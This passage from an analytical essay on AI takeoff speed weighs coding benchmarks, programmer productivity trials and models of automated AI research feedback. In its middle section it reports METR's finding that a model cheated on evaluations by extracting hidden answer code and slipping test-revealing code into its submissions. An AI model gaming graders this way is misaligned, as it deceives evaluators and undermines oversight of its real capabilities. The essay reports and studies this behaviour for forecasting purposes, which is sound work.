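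Kokotajlo considers a takeoff slow if, by the time of the crucial events, AI has already caused some minor disasters, people understand the risk, and power is spread among many groups and systems. These conditions are harder to graph, and they don't always coincide with gradual economic growth. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI alarms everyone for years and makes a lot of money, but new products spread so slowly that world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a government takes over the country's largest data centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

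## Whether benchmark gains carry over to useful work

AI should change how much its users get done long before it doubles world output. Programmers are the best group to watch, because they adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. AI companies also compete openly on coding benchmarks, so one can compare the scores with what programmers produce.

Christiano's argument predicts that benchmark scores will rise smoothly if developers are trying to improve them. It predicts smooth gains in usefulness only if usefulness rises along with the scores.

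### How competition separates a score from an ability

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from public Python projects. Each is based on a real report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies automated tests that it isn't shown.

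Developers who compete on such a benchmark have a reason to keep anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes the model better at programming. Suppose a model can fix 60 of 100 bugs unaided, and its training data happen to include the answers to 20 of the 100. It would have fixed about 12 of those anyway, so its score rises to about 68. This can happen without cheating, because the projects are public and developers train on public code. But a developer who removes the leaked answers will appear to have a worse model than a rival who leaves them in.

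OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 49 problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. One problem involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of programs, and its tests check for a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't include this name, so a correct solution that uses a different one can fail.

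Faulty tests can require a function name that the problem description doesn't give, and a model that has memorised the original fix can supply it. Leaked answers therefore help most on problems with faulty tests, which make up a growing share of the unsolved problems as models master the rest. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it relied on memorised release notes for a setting that the tests required but the description didn't spell out. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

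OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

The same faults can make models look worse than they are. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was close to the highest score that could be expected of a model that didn't cheat. The slow progress of those six months is therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

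### The replacement test

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had identified 249. Some had overly strict tests or misleading instructions, while others had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

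If 30% of the tasks are broken and 70% are sound, the best model's score of 80.3% must include at least 10 percentage points from broken tasks. Lax tests explain some of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

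Broken tasks can't explain most of the rise, though. When the record was 23.3%, the best model had solved at most a third of the sound tasks (23.3 ÷ 70). Eight months later, the best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks. Even if every failure was on a sound task, it solved 72% of the sound ones (50.3 ÷ 70). Success on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 38 points, assuming the audit found nearly all the broken ones. Leaked or copied answers may explain some of that rise, but explaining all of it would require a great deal of copying.

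### Models that exploit the grader

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the test while taking it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, its preliminary submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the tests would check.

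Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about a year and a half. METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

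METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability, because most real work has no hidden answer to find. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR relied instead on Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

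Cheating could also create a false jump or hide a real one. If one generation of models cheats a lot, progress will seem to stall under METR's usual rule. If developers then train the next generation to be honest, its horizon may jump even though it is only slightly more capable.

### Passing the tests and being useful

Even an honest solution that passes sound tests may be unwanted. METR (2026) asked maintainers of some SWE-bench projects whether they would accept AI-written fixes into their code. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

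The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally hear the maintainer's objections and try again, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of better work. But it suggests why training might favour passing tests over writing good code. A computer can run the tests millions of times for very little money, but only an experienced person can judge whether a fix will make the program harder to maintain.

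How much a user gains depends on how often the AI's work is good enough to keep. Imagine that a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a fix or 20 minutes to check one written by AI, and starts again from scratch if the AI's version is no good. The average time per fix is then

20 + 60 × (1 − share of AI fixes worth keeping)

If a quarter are worth keeping, the programmer needs 65 minutes on average and would be better off without AI. If half are, the average is 50 minutes, and if nine in ten are, it is 26. AI that improves steadily would be useless to this programmer until the share reached one third, and increasingly valuable after that. Work varies in difficulty, though, so the overall effect should be more gradual.

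### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI helps skilled programmers in practice. Sixteen programmers chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings.

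The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which already did well on coding benchmarks. But these programmers knew their projects thoroughly, and the projects had very high standards, so AI could help them less than it might elsewhere. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that the result would hold in other settings or for later models.

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

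The true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time on five tasks out of ten and makes no difference to the other five, it saves 25% on average. If programmers hold back three of the tasks it helps with, researchers will measure a saving of only 14%. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so trials of this kind may become least reliable when AI has the largest effect on work.

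Surveys avoid this problem but have others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of ten, though the display hardly matters to the project. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later.

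The respondents may well be exaggerating, as the programmers in the first trial did. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Very few of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. Separately, METR (2026) estimated from records of seven staff members' work with an AI coding tool that it had reduced the effort on the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis presents this range as a loose upper limit on the real benefit.

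### From more code to more software

Company records cover far more people than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per engineer. From early 2025 to April 2026, the average number of pull requests each active developer wrote rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times as many.

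He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, as a public target can encourage them to do. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. The timing of the increase also matched each developer's own use of AI rather than the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached twice its earlier level after nine months.

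AI accounted for only part of the doubling. In the preferred estimate of He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies might see smaller gains.

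Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This may help reconcile the study with the first METR trial, whose programmers worked on large, mature projects.

Meanwhile, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company met its target partly by changing how it checked the work. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure wouldn't reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

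Having more code doesn't necessarily mean having more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of adopting all the kinds of AI tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

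| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

The closer a measure is to something people can use, the less it rose. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps were appearing across four app stores, but total use of new apps had not risen. Those apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

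Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains after AI has written the code, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the simplest version, with a single human stage and equal weight on both inputs,

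output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work on it.

| Code (A) | Human work (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.6 |

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and a hundredfold increase raises it by only 26%. Once there is plenty of code, output depends almost entirely on how much of it humans can review and release. A model could therefore become vastly better at writing code without raising output much, until AI started to do the reviewing and releasing as well.

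### A trial in the laboratory

There is less evidence outside software. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only one of the two groups could use language models. Models of that generation did well on biology benchmarks, but they gave the novices no significant advantage.

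A benchmark tests a model's answers, but these novices also had to know what to ask, judge the replies and do the hands-on work themselves. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. The result is still a reason not to infer what people can do with a model from how well the model does on its own.

### Why the scores still carry information

Scores on many different benchmarks have risen together, as Epoch AI's index shows. Memorising the answers to SWE-bench wouldn't help a model solve new mathematics problems or the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, so a shared ability seems a better explanation than each benchmark's answers having leaked separately. Developers may be training for all the famous benchmarks at once, but that doesn't explain OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts as easily, though mathematics with proofs a computer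 can check is also easy to score.

People also take time to learn what AI can do. The developers in He and colleagues' study took about nine months to double their output. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold. A study of AI at work therefore mostly measures how well people use last year's models, or how well they use newer models with the habits they learned on older ones. The software around a model can also matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Disappointing results in ordinary work may sometimes mean only that nobody has built the right tools yet.

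### What a changing gap would mean for takeoff

A stable gap between scores and useful work would cause few problems for forecasting. Suppose the tasks that models can reliably handle in ordinary jobs are only a tenth as long as those they complete on METR's tests. If both lengths double every four months, ordinary work lags about 13 months behind the tests. Forecasters who knew the lag could add 13 months to a forecast based on test scores, and smooth gains in scores would mean smooth gains in usefulness, as Christiano's argument requires.

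A widening gap is harder to interpret. If it comes from leaked answers and exploited graders, AI is less capable than it looks, and takeoff will come later than the trends suggest. But if it comes from slow adoption, or from one stage of the work still needing a human, the ability is real and much of it is unused. This overhang could make takeoff more sudden. In the table above, making the human stage ten times as productive raises output from 1.26 to 12.6 without any improvement in AI's ability to write code.

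Testing models on problems that developers have never seen is one way to tell these explanations apart. If models do much worse on them than on older problems of the same difficulty, their scores on the older problems were inflated. If they do equally well but companies still get little out of them, the obstacle is something other than inflated scores. The study by He and colleagues suggests that companies can remove such an obstacle gradually, since the switch to AI review took months, though that was still very quick by the standards of most industries.

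If the gap between benchmark scores and useful work closed, useful work would grow faster than the scores. Something similar happens when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. SWE-bench Verified's record rose by only six points in the six months to February 2026, while output per developer at He and colleagues' company rose about 1.7-fold between July 2025 and April 2026. A takeoff could then surprise people who track benchmarks, even if usefulness had been rising smoothly.

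It is hard to tell which of these is happening now, because the measures have different units. METR's figures for the best models' time horizon rose about twelvefold between February 2025 and February 2026, while workers' estimates of AI's value rose from 1.3 times to 2 times over roughly the same period. Nobody knows how much value a twelvefold increase in task length should add, so these figures don't show that usefulness is falling behind.

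METR's study of maintainers comes closest to a fair comparison, because it judged the same code both by tests and by maintainers' review. It covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025. If maintainers reviewed the work of each new generation, the share of passing fixes they accepted would show whether the gap was closing. If that share stayed near half while scores rose, it would mean the tests still track usefulness, even though they exaggerate it. A falling share would mean developers were getting better at passing tests faster than at writing code people want.

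## Whether automating AI research makes progress gradual or sudden

Christiano's argument implies that AI will get steadily better at AI research, the ability that matters most for takeoff, if many developers are trying to improve that ability. Many developers now say openly that they are. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

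Developers can also train AI systems for research more easily than for most other kinds of work, as Reed accepts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

But steady effort may not be enough to keep progress gradual. A better car does little to speed up the design of the next one, whereas an AI that is better at AI research can start work on its successor straight away.

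### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, just as one would expect culture to overtake biological evolution once it was as fast, without having to be infinitely fast. Around the crossover, he thinks AI will take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. After that, the doubling time might shorten from twelve months to six and then to three.

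Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles every year. The yearly total goes from 1.125 to 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and then 5. It rises by 11% in the first year and by 50% in the year after AI's contribution equals that of humans. Progress speeds up noticeably around that point but doesn't jump.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such a crossover. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said this would be cool to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important.

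He also asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the speed of the whole process, including its bottlenecks, so his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper always held the process back.

In their 2021 disagreement, Yudkowsky thought a powerful prototype might appear that nobody had used to automate much research, because earlier versions weren't useful enough or big companies hadn't adopted them. AI companies now use each model heavily to build the next one, so this now seems unlikely for the kind of AI they are developing. It could still happen with a neglected method of the sort Byrnes expects.

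### A simple model of research feedback

Research feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. Let R be all the research that anyone has ever done, and suppose that

S = R^r

A low r means that ideas quickly get harder to find. To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of S also doubles the speed of research. Therefore

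length of next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of last doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this many months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 174 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last. Research only becomes twice as fast with each doubling, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.8 times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up.

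Being slightly above the threshold at r = 1 makes little difference at first, as with the threshold in a nuclear pile. The second doubling comes only about six weeks sooner at r = 1.2 than at r = 1.

Christiano's sequence of twelve, six and three months is faster than anything in the table. Fully automated research would take about four and a half years to shorten the doubling time from twelve months to six with r at 1.2, and a little under two years with r at 1.9. But progress could speed up faster than this while AI is still replacing human researchers, because AI would be improving and doing a larger share of the work at the same time.

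### Computing power, people and time

The model leaves out everything research needs except researchers. AI experiments need chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for work other than final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

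*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion unless researchers and computing power can readily replace each other. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest an explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

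Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed for any given model, the developer can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But the developer can also train a much more powerful model on the same chips, and each experiment to test ideas for that model may need as much computing power as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of how algorithms can depend on chips. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used in training, and suppose that

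capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however much better the algorithms get. If A is far above T, ten times the computing power raises capability a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold if A were the limit. Automated research could therefore build up an overhang of good algorithms and appear to stall until a new data centre supplied the computing power to use them.

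People can also slow research down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude writes more of the code. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Suppose automated research doubled the quality of software every month, and training a new model took three months. Each model would be eight times better than the last, so progress would look abrupt to anyone who saw only the finished models. Developers might avoid these jumps by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training.

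### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's 2023 model includes both feedback and bottlenecks. He used it to estimate that AI might take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Scott Alexander explained the model on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson guessed that doing all the tasks would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times.

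At first, more spending closes this gap. Investors see impressive demonstrations and pay for larger training runs, and at some point the world recognises AI's importance and spends on it at wartime levels. Then AI takes over more of the research on algorithms and chips.

Davidson roughly calculated how strong the second effect could be. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of software in two years, the doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposed that a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI could do everything a researcher does. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could run about 100 million copies. He estimated that the first doubling after that would take about a month.

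In Davidson's model, the doubling time falls in stages because weaker AI already does a growing share of the research before the 100 million AI copies join. The change would be a jump if they joined a field in which people still did all the work.

The model also assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest. It represents this with a parameter, ρ, which Davidson set at −0.5. In the simplest case, with equal weight on human work H and AI work A,

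output = (½H^(−0.5) + ½A^(−0.5))^(−2)

If H and A both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in A raises output 3.3-fold, and no increase in A can raise it more than fourfold. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* similarly finds that unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed the same.

Some of the model's inputs now look too cautious. Davidson expected the world to start taking AI seriously around 2034, which in 2023 Alexander already thought was far too late. Davidson's central estimate was human-level AI in 2043 and superintelligence one to twelve months later, though the speed of that last stage remains untested.

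Alexander found that most changes to the model's settings moved the dates without removing the explosion, though the "conservative" settings removed it. The model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because it assumes that more effective compute makes AI smoothly more capable. That assumption largely leaves out the possibility of a new method that works much better, and it is partly why the model's takeoff is gradual.

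### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Chan and colleagues used estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that fully automated research speeds up. But the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model than the one above:

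growth rate of software ∝ (researchers)^λ ÷ (software level)^β

Here λ is the benefit of having more researchers at once, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

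A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, it takes about three years. Progress accelerates in each case, but how quickly depends on λ and r, which nobody has measured well.

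The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. They also leave out most improvements made after an AI model's initial training, which could make them too low. Economists have mostly tested models of this kind on industries that improved by a few percent a year.

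*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to test whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself without more people or chips. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year, so 15% more research effort should eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to raise the index by one point. So if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, one improvement leads to another at least as large.

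The paper estimates that each point has actually raised productivity by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

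The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop may be even weaker. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, above the threshold. According to the paper, the benefit per point is probably rising, and self-sustaining acceleration in the near future is possible.

### What AI companies measure

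The most dramatic evidence of automation comes from narrow tasks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the speed-up Claude could achieve on a piece of code for training AI rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year.

Speeding up code is an ideal task for AI, because a computer can time the new code and immediately check whether it is faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most with work that is this easy to check, and warns that the result could be a temporary growth spurt. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half.

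Broader measures have changed less. AI's share of the code that Anthropic accepts rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Lines of code accepted per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that they were four times as productive, but *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether such estimates are credible. In an earlier post, Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would have little value.

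Anthropic also grades its research tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In more than 90% of cases, AI did at least large parts of the work under close human direction, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

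A share like this can rise suddenly even if ability improves smoothly. If many tasks were already close to counting as "leads" in February, a modest improvement in AI could have moved a quarter of the work into that category. The grading is also open to question. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that Claude models studied how people did them and graded AI's part.

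If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. But the tasks it leads still take some time, and people have to supervise, which reduces the gain.

The overall pace of AI progress has changed least. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that pace. In an earlier system card, quoted by Redwood Research, it estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it had so far to double overall progress. Redwood Research interprets this as people working about 40 times as fast, but thinks about 5 times would be enough to double progress.

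This disagreement makes a large difference to forecasts. If the rate of progress scales as a fixed power of how fast people work, speeding them up tenfold would make progress about 1.5 times faster on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times faster on Redwood Research's. On Redwood's estimate, if staff really were four times as productive, progress would already be about 1.8 times faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

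The number of AI agents also shows how far they are from replacing researchers. Anthropic had about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any one time in August, while the leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. If the agents were as good as those researchers, they should have transformed the pace of progress, unless chips or some other bottleneck prevented it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched human experts and cost no more to run than it does now, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They divide OpenAI's capacity of about 10 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces doing a researcher's daily work, which gives 20 million.

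### Tests of AI doing research

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose what to work on. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

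Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Meanwhile, the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, the company reported in July. This growth suggests that its researchers found AI worth using, but it doesn't measure how much research progress they made with it.

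Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few independent tests, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

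Two cases are too few to estimate how often automated AI research succeeds, and other attempts have gone better. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main conference. They also cite AI systems that found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did.

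Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer. Anthropic has measured judgement more directly, by comparing the research decisions of people and AI. Its 2025 models did better than people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This improvement is much smaller than AI's improvement at speeding up code. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

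Developers therefore only partly meet Christiano's condition. They are trying to automate research, whereas evolution was not optimising for culture. But they can most easily train and measure AI on the parts of research that give quick, clear feedback. Progress on those parts may be a poor guide to progress on the rest, just as the driving schools' pass rates were to how well they taught. Developers can see this gap in advance, and several companies are working to close it, so the missing abilities seem less likely to arrive all at once, as culture did.

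### Gradual at first, fast at the end

If AI's judgement about research improves slowly, it could remain the bottleneck while AI gets better at everything else. Progress would then speed up a great deal once AI could also judge research. Whether this speed-up happened over years or within months would depend on how evenly AI took over the remaining human work. Christiano expects people to be adding only a little by then, but this is less likely if all other work has to wait for the last human task.

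Progress could speed up greatly even without a bottleneck of this kind. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, fully automated research takes about a year to make progress three times faster, and only four or five more months to make it ten times faster. The acceleration follows the same equation throughout, but the doubling time shortens by only about five weeks in the first six months.

The equation would eventually stop applying, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. A shortage of chips or slow experiments might stop the acceleration much sooner. But nobody knows where those limits are, and ten doublings before software reaches them would make it about a thousand times better.

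People outside AI companies may also notice little until late. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a fast takeoff in which AI's abilities grow rapidly but smoothly while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, AI produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. She contrasts this with a slower view, in which AI can't improve so quickly until machines also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. On that view, people would see factories changing before AI took over all of science, though the whole process would still take only a few years.

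Davidson also allowed for an uneven takeoff. His 2023 report counted a takeoff as slow if each doubling of world output takes at least half as long as the one before, and as fast if any doubling takes a quarter as long or less. The five doublings since 1913 all took more than half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half as long. He also gave more than a 20% chance that some doubling would take less than an eighth as long.

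*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, then measure how much progress each team makes. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, then millions of automated researchers would speed up progress much less than their number might lead us to expect.
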